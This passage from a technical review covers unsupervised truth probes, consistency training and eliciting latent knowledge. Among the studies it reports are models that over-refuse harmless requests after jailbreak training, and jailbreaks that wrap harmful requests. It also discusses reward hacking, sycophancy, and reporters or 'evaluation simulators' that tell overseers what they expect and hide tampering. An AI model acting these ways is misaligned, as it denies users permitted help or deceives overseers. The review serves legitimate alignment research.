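CCS and CRC need no labels, so they can also train on questions that people can't check. Doing so made them much worse, which removes the main practical advantage of an unsupervised method. Encouragingly, when they did well on Alice's easy questions, they usually also did well on Bob's hard ones. A labelled probe could do well on the easy questions but fail on the hard ones because it had learned to predict the model's output.

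The prompt template strongly affected these methods. With Mistral 7B and a single template, CCS closed 67% of the gap and CRC 59%. When each question used one of at least ten differently worded templates, these figures fell to −1% and 6%. The labelled classifier on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, so the information was still there. When the researchers ended every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct, CCS recovered to 52% and CRC to 64%. Variation in wording evidently interferes with an unsupervised probe, a problem that paraphrase invariance should solve.

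### What the extra conditions added

It helped very little. When EleutherAI averaged over all layers of the models and used prompts that ended with a standard question, the transfer AUROC was:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.630 |
| CRC | 0.611 |

These figures include layers that contain little relevant information, so they are lower than those Mallen and colleagues obtained by choosing a layer. The researchers call all the effects small and consider the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. Labels helped somewhat, but no more than the variance term, which the researchers had expected to be useless because it has no logical justification. At the earliest layer with good performance on the training questions, nearly every combination that included the variance term worked.

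Surprisingly, negation consistency lowered performance over all layers, and the best settings all left it out. By the reasoning in the toy example, a probe trained without it could easily learn topic instead of truth. EleutherAI helps protect against this at test time by always subtracting the probe's output for $x^-$ from its output for $x^+$, which cancels anything the two texts share. This may explain why the probe can do without the negation consistency term, but not why the term lowers performance.

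The benchmark may also suit the method poorly. The probes read activations at the answer word, but the fine-tuning trained the models to behave like Alice or Bob only at the end of the question.

EleutherAI accurately cites another negative result for paraphrase invariance, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The strong model rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised it for answering the two versions differently, an idea taken from image methods such as DINO. This brought no improvement on a selected subset of language datasets. The evidence is limited because the experiment was preliminary, not thoroughly tuned, and reported in a few lines of an appendix. It also retrained the whole model on weak labels, which is a different problem from finding a direction in a fixed model's activations.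 Together, the two results make a large benefit from paraphrase invariance unlikely for the models of 2023. EleutherAI thinks the idea may work better with more capable models.

### Distractions that flip

A feature that is the same in both texts of a contrast pair can sometimes mislead CCS, even though it can't flip between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which every prompt about a film review ends with one of two random words, such as "banana" or "shed". Both texts in a pair end with the same word. With Mistral 7B, CCS identified the review's sentiment only 53% of the time, and many probes detected the random word instead.

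A model may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction has the value $+1$ for "positive" with "banana" or "negative" with "shed", and $-1$ for the other two combinations. The two texts in every pair then have opposite values, so the direction satisfies negation consistency perfectly. The usual normalisation doesn't remove it, because half of the "positive" texts have the value $+1$ and half have $-1$, so their average is zero.

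*Cluster normalisation* removes this direction as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever flips between them and leaves what they share.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar. In this experiment, the groups should correspond to the random words.
3. Normalise the activations separately within each group, then train the probe as usual.

In the "banana" group, every "positive" text has the value $+1$, so subtracting the group's average leaves nothing. Nobody has to know in advance what the distraction is. The method raised accuracy in two experiments:

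| Probe | Random words, usual normalisation | Random words, by cluster | Stated opinion, usual normalisation | Stated opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| CRC | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

In the second experiment, each prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of the review, chosen at random. These opinions interfered with CRC less than with CCS, and clustering hardly changed CRC's accuracy.

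Laurito and colleagues note that cluster normalisation requires the pair averages to contain no information about the right answer. That isn't guaranteed with film reviews, since both texts in a pair contain the whole review. If the groups happened to separate good reviews from bad ones, "positive" would be true throughout one group and false throughout the other, and normalisation would remove truth along with the distraction. The improved accuracy suggests that this mostly didn't happen here. The method made no difference when the problem was the prompt template. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS with cluster normalisation reached 65% accuracy with a plain prompt and 76% with one that described a careful professor.

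### Negating the statement as well as the answer

CCS changes the answer while keeping the question fixed. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) change both. They take a statement and an opposing one, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and train a CCS probe on the results. Their statements are safe or harmful claims about social groups rather than ordinary facts, and they want to know whether a model's activations represent the opposing statements consistently.

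Let $x$ be the safe statement and $\bar x$ the harmful one. Agreeing with one should go with rejecting the other, so $p(x^+)$ should equal $p(\bar x^-)$ and $p(x^-)$ should equal $p(\bar x^+)$. *Polar consistency* measures the departure from this:

$$\text{PC}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(p(x^+)-p(\bar x^-)\big)^2+\big(p(x^-)-p(\bar x^+)\big)^2\Big]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_1)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_2)$$

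Here $\Delta_1=p(x^+)-p(\bar x^+)$ and $\Delta_2=p(\bar x^-)-p(x^-)$. The score is negative if the probe prefers one statement when the answer is "Yes" and contradicts that preference when the answer is "No". The *contradiction index* measures how far the probe accepts or rejects both statements:

$$\text{CI}=p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+)+p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-)$$

Working out the scores for four simple probes shows why both are necessary:

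| What the probe detects | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement is true | 0 | 0 |
| The answer "Yes" | 0 | 1 |
| The word "not" in the statement | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Zeros on both scores don't show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that always picks the version without "not" would also get them. Accuracy on labelled pairs can reveal such a probe. "Not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so the probe would do little better than guessing.

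Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models and ran a control that replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least two billion parameters, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between strictly negated pairs and a mixture with other contrasting statements changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The scores therefore depend much more on negation than on the type of pair. They also tended to be better in models trained to follow instructions.

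Some of the mixed pairs, however, are not negations. One pairs the claim that women are too emotional to lead with the claim that they are effective leaders in many fields. Both could be false, so a probe that classified both as false would be consistent, but the index would count this as a contradiction. Even in layers of the larger models where the probe separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time, the median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to the 0.5 of a probe that detects nothing than to the 0 of a confident and consistent one.

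## Which prompt changes a consistency-trained language model should ignore

Training a language model itself, rather than a probe, to agree across prompts can teach it to ignore something it needs if the prompts are badly paired. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give such methods a common form in which prompts related by $R$ must have answers related by $S$. For invariance, $R$ relates prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail and $S$ requires the same answer, but it is difficult to decide which details are irrelevant.

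### The answer to a clean prompt as the target

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency called *sycophancy*. They may also produce step-by-step reasoning that justifies the user's answer without mentioning that the user suggested it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which has three steps:

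1. Give the model a question without any hint, the *clean prompt*, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

The user's suggestion is sometimes right, so always rejecting it doesn't work. The method doesn't need questions labelled with correct answers. If the model gets a question wrong without a suggestion, it learns to give the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests. The recorded responses stay fixed during training, so giving one answer to every question would not minimise the loss.

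Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples and an equal number of ordinary instructions. A control model trained on its own responses to clean prompts. They then measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it, in percentage points:

| What the prompt contains | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
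| The question "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for the wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the figures show how often the model changed its answer. Training on one cue reduced the effect of several others, but it barely changed the effect of arguments and did not change the effect of option order. Option order has no clean version, because the options have to appear in some order. The model also did not become more consistent across paraphrases. The entropy of its answers to ten versions of a question was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. BCT seems to have taught the model to ignore a family of cues rather than to be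 consistent in general.

Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, it fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. If a user wants a sentence copied exactly, its errors are part of the task, and a model that has learned to disregard users' mistakes may correct them.

### Matching outputs or activations

BCT matches the words of the response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with *activation consistency training* (ACT), which matches the model's internal state before it begins to answer. Its loss is

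$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

Here $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the prompt with the added cue, and $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$ of a model with weights $\theta$. The initial weights $\theta_0$ provide a fixed target. The average covers only the text that both prompts end with, because matching every position made training unstable.

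The researchers applied both methods to sycophancy and to *jailbreaks*, prompts that surround a harmful request with text meant to make the model comply. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: resists the user's wrong answer | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers clean questions correctly | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
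| Gemini 2.5 Flash: complies with jailbreaks | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in this test, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests. The jailbreak training data included only requests that the model should refuse, so nothing in it penalised refusing whenever a prompt looked suspicious. Adding pairs in which the same kind of text surrounds a harmless request would presumably help, and Irpan and colleagues expect that suitable harmless examples would solve the problem.

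Both methods copy the model's behaviour on clean prompts, whether good or bad. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have a particular fault and then applied consistency training. BCT and ACT reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 48.5 and 55.2 points respectively, but increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points.

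Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic already. This seems inconsistent with their example of a clean prompt, which asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. The result also depends on the starting model. Averaged over their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions.

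In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy more than BCT did by matching other parts of the network's internal state. But in a separate test, one of their methods also made the model behave worse in benign cases.

### Labels that predict one another

BCT needs a clean prompt that the model already handles well. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement among the answers to many different questions instead. Given a set of unlabelled claims $x_i$, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, it searches for true-or-false labels $y_i$ that maximise

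$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled set and $P$ is the probability that a language model assigns to a label after reading all the other labelled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

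One of the paper's examples has four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. If exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, four labellings are possible. Two of these follow a single pattern, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. Both are consistent, but the model assigns the first a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. The CCS loss has no such means of distinguishing true claims from false ones.

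There are too many possible labellings to check them all. ICM typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared their accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on labels from outside and with CCS probes:

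| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

The outside labels for Alpaca came from crowd workers, and those for the other two tasks were the benchmarks' correct answers. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

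Mutual predictability accounts for most of this success. Removing the contradiction term lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca, however, the search without it nearly always gave every example the same label, so the term prevents collapse much as the spread term does for images.

ICM fails when the concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of paired poems in which the poem labeled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result. It treats coherence as favoring sets of answers to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, and nothing in pretraining makes the model likely to prefer poems that mention the sun.

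In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether methods simpler than ICM would do as well. One method put randomly labelled examples in the prompt. Another, *bootstrapping*, used the model's own predictions as the examples for the next round. A third removed contradictions from the model's initial predictions and fine-tuned on the rest. The third nearly matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example came within a point of prompting with correctly labelled ones. These benchmarks therefore show that the models already had the ability, but are weak evidence that ICM's search is needed to bring it out.

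The TruthfulQA result may also be inflated. The consistency rule there used information about which responses share a correct label, so one obviously false response could reveal that others were false. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM themselves on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without labels would not know when to stop.

### When the added words matter

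ICM's rule that two different answers can't both be correct is safe for most maths problems. Rules about what to ignore in a prompt are riskier, because the same kind of remark can be noise in one question and evidence in another:

| Question | Added words | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | I think it's 112. | Yes |
| Is my headache a migraine? | I think it is. | No |
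| How many days are there in March? | Today is 5 December. | Yes |
| How many days are left until 1 March? | Today is 5 December. | No |
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | I'm making tea for a toddler. | Yes |
| How hot should I serve this tea? | It's for a toddler. | No |

The user's opinion about the headache is evidence because the user can feel it. Suppose that a doctor, going by the other symptoms, puts the probability of migraine at 30%. Suppose also that 80% of people with a migraine would say they think they have one, compared with 20% of people with other headaches. After hearing the opinion, the doctor should raise the probability to

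$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63$$

For 17 × 6, somebody who can multiply already gives 102 a probability of 1, and no opinion changes that.

In general, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X$ the question, $C$ the added words and $K$ what a well-informed answerer knows. The model should ignore the added words if

$$P(Y\mid X,C,K)=P(Y\mid X,K)$$

To apply Achille and Soatto's definition of a nuisance to each question, the designer has to ask whether a well-informed person would change their answer after reading the added words. If so, a model that has learned to ignore those words is over-invariant, like an image encoder that no longer represents a flower's colour.

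Language models have an advantage over general-purpose image encoders here, because a prompt usually states the task. A designer can therefore pair the arithmetic question with a version that contains the user's opinion and leave out the headache question.

The result of the test depends on whose knowledge $K$ describes. A model that can't do the multiplication has some reason to trust a user who can. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available to the model at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, BCT can go wrong even in arithmetic, by training the model to stick to a bad guess. Defining $K$ as a well-informed answerer's knowledge avoids rewarding agreement with users but doesn't teach a model to admit that it doesn't know.

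The response may need to change even when the answer should stay the same. A user who says that 17 × 6 is 112 may want to know where the calculation went wrong, but a response recorded from the clean prompt, which doesn't include the 112, can't address the mistake. Training the model to match that response exactly therefore keeps the whole response fixed, when only the answer should be.

### Who has to apply the test

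Chua et al. and Irpan et al. mostly avoided the problem in their sycophancy experiments by using multiple-choice questions with factual answers, which don't depend on the user's opinion. Irpan et al. acknowledge that people still have to choose the clean prompts, the additions and the filters.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language-model pipeline to build about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Each pair has its own label saying whether the difference affects what a correct response must contain, under a policy developed with domain experts. For example, a patient's sex matters for some medical questions, but not for how to book an appointment.

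For prompt pairs in which the difference shouldn't matter, the model was trained to give responses of equal quality, as scored by a reward model, rather than identical responses. The reward model may favour one group, so one version of the method rewrites the responses to refer to the same person and scores them under the same prompt. The trained models treated the two groups more equally and still adapted their responses when the difference was relevant.

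A designer can sometimes tell that a detail is irrelevant without knowing the correct answer. Anyone can see, without doing the multiplication, that a user's opinion has no effect on the product of two large numbers. But in specialised fields, knowing which details matter is a large part of the expertise. Somebody who doesn't know that a gene variant affects the dose of a drug might label the variant irrelevant. Asking the model to judge relevance doesn't remove the problem, because a model that gives users' opinions too much weight may also judge them relevant.

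### Models that stop responding to evidence

Current models still react to prompt changes they should ignore. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that even minimal, uninformative context changed the predictions of every model tested. But work in 2026 found that making a model less sycophantic can also make it less responsive to good evidence.

Shapira and colleagues added a suggested answer to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a more credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user and 27% of those from the credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also failed to adopt many correct suggestions.

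Differences between models could reflect how confident they were in their original answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction that mentioned only the user. These measures reduced both sycophancy and agreement with credible sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar effect of training. They tested four small open models on four datasets and measured two rates:

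- *unsupported yielding*, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without giving evidence;
- *rational updating*, how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note that supports the right one.

They trained the models to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure, which has a similar aim to BCT but uses a different method. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating also fell, though sometimes by only a point or two. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating by 53.7. When the user presented the note as a personal opinion, updating fell by 48.9 points.

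Training on both kinds of example at once largely solved the problem in that case. Yielding fell by 26.4 points and updating rose slightly. However, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The notes always supported the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way can distinguish good evidence from bad.

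## Why preserving meaning does not separate truth from predicted human belief

A truth probe can handle every paraphrase and negation correctly and still track what people would believe instead of what is true. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, which is easier with some estimate of what those people believe. This estimate is the model's *predicted human belief*. It usually agrees with the truth, but researchers want truth probes mainly for the cases where it doesn't.

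### The argument from meaning

The problem follows from four premises:

1. A meaning-preserving change, such as a good paraphrase, turns a statement $s$ into another statement $t(s)$ with the same meaning, so $m(t(s))=m(s)$.
2. Any output $g(m(s))$ that depends only on the meaning is therefore the same for both statements.
3. Truth is such an output because, given the facts, a statement's meaning settles whether it is true.
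4. Predicted human belief is also such an output, provided that people respond to what a statement means and not to its wording.

Invariance to meaning-preserving changes therefore can't favour truth over predicted human belief. The same problem arises in the toy pictures when an augmentation changes neither shape nor colour. Both features stay the same in every view of a picture, so making more views doesn't help to tell them apart.

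Negation doesn't separate truth from predicted human belief either, because someone who believes a statement normally disbelieves its negation. Predicted belief therefore flips just as truth does. In the table below, 1 means "true" or "believed" and 0 means the opposite. The three labels are for the statement, its paraphrase and its negation, in that order. The saying about lightning is a common misconception.

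| Statement | Paraphrase | Negation | Truth | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water. | Ice stays afloat in water. | Ice does not float on water. | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Spiders have six legs. | A spider has half a dozen legs. | Spiders do not have six legs. | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| The Moon orbits the Earth. | The Moon goes round the Earth. | The Moon does not orbit the Earth. | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
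| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | Lightning never hits one spot more than once. | Lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice. | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

A probe for truth gives the lightning statement 0 and its negation 1, so its CCS loss is $[0-(1-1)]^2+\min\{0,1\}^2=0$. A probe for predicted belief gives them 1 and 0, so its loss is $[1-(1-0)]^2+\min\{1,0\}^2=0$. Both probes give a statement and its paraphrase the same value, so a penalty on the difference between those values is also zero for both probes.

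There are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ ways to label the twelve sentences with zeros and ones. The paraphrase and negation checks rule out all but $2^4=16$, one for each way of labelling the four original statements. The remaining 16 include one that matches the truth, one that matches predicted human belief, and one that marks as true the claims that spiders have six legs and that ice sinks.

When the model is unsure whether a misconception is true, the CCS loss can be lower for predicted human belief than for the model's own belief. If the model gives the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7, the loss for the model's belief is $0.3^2=0.09$. If people are nearly certain of the saying, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the loss for predicted belief is $0.02^2=0.0004$.

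### Coherent beliefs pass every logical check

More logical conditions, such as those on conjunctions and implications, would rule out many more labellings. They still can't rule out a coherent set of false beliefs. Suppose that somebody spreads their confidence over the ways the world might be, giving each possible world $w$ a weight $q(w)$, with weights that sum to 1. Their probability for a statement $A$ is the total weight of the worlds where it holds:

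$$p(A)=\sum_{w\,:\,A\text{ is true in }w} q(w)$$

These probabilities obey every law of logic and probability, whatever the weights. For example, the worlds where both $A$ and $B$ hold are among those where $A$ holds, so $p(A\text{ and }B)$ can't exceed $p(A)$. Truth is the special case where all the weight is on the actual world. A well-informed model and a mistaken but coherent person have different weights, but both sets of probabilities obey these laws.

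Logic can rule out only what is false in every possible world, so a probe needs some other source of information to identify the actual one.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem for a model trained to answer questions. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A *reporter* with access to the predictor's internal computation answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

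Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is and expresses it in human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show an old picture of it. The predictor must represent this trick in some form to predict the picture correctly. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, whereas the human simulator reports that it is safe. Rewording the question changes neither answer. If the people labelling the training examples make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake.

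Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing answers across situations. Two situations might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator that treats each situation separately would report tampering only in that one, which might look suspicious. But another bad reporter could search for answers that satisfy whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth, but they call this argument "very far from watertight". Finding a consistent set of false answers might take so much computation that answering honestly is easier.

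*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal argument into theorems. It defines an *evaluation simulator* as an agent whose answers match the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside the training conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

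This second theorem assumes that the training method has no preference between agents that perform equally well in training. It doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't rule out methods that favour an agent because of how it works internally. Truth probes are an attempt to use such internal information, which leaves the question of whether unsupervised probes find truth in practice.

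### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss leaves the answer completely open. For their first theorem, take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question $q$, and let the probe output

$$p(x^+)=h(q),\qquad p(x^-)=1-h(q)$$

A probe can reach zero loss by outputting one for "Yes" and zero for "No" when a question has some property, and the reverse when it doesn't, because the two outputs then always sum to one and one of them is always zero. The property could be that "Yes" is the right answer, that most people would answer "Yes", or that the question has an even number of letters. Requiring the outputs to stay the same under paraphrase would rule out the letter-count property, but not the property that most people would answer "Yes".

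Their second theorem covers probes that don't reach zero loss. Take any probe and any way $g$ of answering the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from $g$, replace both of its probabilities, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, by one minus their value. The probe now answers every question as $g$ does. The replacement only changes the sign of $p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1$, so the consistency term, which is the square of this quantity, stays the same. The original confidence term can change, because it favours low probabilities over high ones, but Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that removes this bias. With that version, for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original.

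These theorems show that the rivals exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, among other things. These could favour truth, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Banana, Alice and the professor

To see which features training finds, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, the top principal component and a clustering method on three language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They repeated each test with 50 random starts.

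With ordinary prompts about film reviews, the methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt, a test that Laurito and colleagues later repeated. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. The principal component and the clusters mostly separated the two added words, and many of the CCS probes identified the word every time. Whether a CCS probe did this depended only on its random starting weights.

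Such words would be unexpected in a real dataset, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and ended with an answer to the question "What do you think?" The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice stated her opinion several times and more forcefully.

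The experiment shows that probes can follow something other than the right answer, but it doesn't establish that they found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possibility. Each text contains Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", and ends with one of the same two words as the answer, so a probe could just detect whether these words match. This match flips within every contrast pair, as does the combination of answer and random word that cluster normalisation removes.

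In a further experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they still did well on other topics. Matching words can't explain this, because the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the new text. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence against unsupervised probes in general.

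The researchers also changed the prompt without adding any distraction. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. It made little difference whether the prompt gave these instructions to a fictional professor or simply stated them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a probe that detects knowledge. The instructions might help the model represent the facts instead of the myths, but nobody could know which prompt to choose without labelled answers.

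Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a classifier trained with labels, using a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and found that neither generalised reliably. They also argue that consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, even if language models do have beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues report that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

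### Real people are less consistent than the argument assumes

Real people's beliefs depend on wording, contrary to what the argument from meaning assumes. Many people think better of an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose a model predicts this accurately, giving "the operation is safe" a probability of 0.8 after the first description and 0.6 after the second. The squared difference is 0.04, so paraphrase invariance penalises a probe that reports these predictions, but would not penalise a probe for truth in this way.

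This gives truth an advantage over a faithful simulation of people, but the advantage may be easy to lose. Suppose the activations have one direction for what people believe on average across wordings, and another for how much a particular wording shifts their belief. The invariance penalty can remove the second direction from the probe and leave the first. The probe's output then tracks average human belief, which passes the check but still includes the misconceptions.

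People also contradict themselves. Someone may know that lightning often hits the same skyscraper and still repeat that it never strikes the same place twice. If they give the skyscraper claim a probability of 0.9 and "lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice" only 0.2, they violate the rule that a claim can't be more probable than what it implies. A check that includes both statements would flag a faithful simulation of this person as inconsistent.

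An idealised simulation could repair the contradiction by raising the 0.2 or lowering the 0.9, and logic doesn't determine which. If a reliable label confirms that lightning does hit the skyscraper repeatedly, only the first repair is possible, and enforcing consistency corrects the misconception. So logical checks can extend the truth from labelled facts to whatever follows from them. They are least useful where a truth probe is most needed, for claims that don't follow from anything people can check.

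### Burns's case for a short list of candidates

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, accepts that a probe may find "what a human would say" and has proposed a way to deal with it. The proposal rests on four hypotheses about future models that know more than people do:

1. Such a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For a random question, it is useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but seldom what Bill Gates in particular would think.
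2. Researchers can list all of these features, for example by finding one consistent feature and then looking for others that are uncorrelated with it.
3. One of the features on the list is what the model itself takes to be true.
4. Researchers can pick out this feature without labels.

Burns guesses that one to three bits would be enough for the final choice, and thinks that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. Burns would separate human belief from the model's own by using questions too hard for people. Human belief should then be near 50/50, while the model's should be confidently "true" or "false". The confidence term in the CCS loss already favours the model's belief in such cases.

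This test works only if people are aware of their own uncertainty. In the vault, somebody watching the false picture is confident that the diamond is safe. Likewise, people who believe the saying about lightning don't give it a 50% chance of being true. The test also requires probe outputs that behave like probabilities, and Fry and colleagues advise against treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

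Listing the candidate features may also be difficult, because truth and human belief agree on most statements. If each is positive for half of the statements and they agree on 90%, their correlation is 0.8. A search that has found one of them and then looks for an uncorrelated feature would therefore miss the other. The search would have to allow strongly correlated features, but then the list could include many slight variations of the same feature.

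Paul Christiano agreed that other truth-like features would be a small problem if the model represents truth very simply, such as by a single direction in its activations. But he argued that training with labels and a preference for simple probes should also find truth in that case. Success would then depend on how simply the model represents truth, not on whether the method uses labels. Christiano thought it more likely than not that this representation would remain simple enough for some time after models surpass people.

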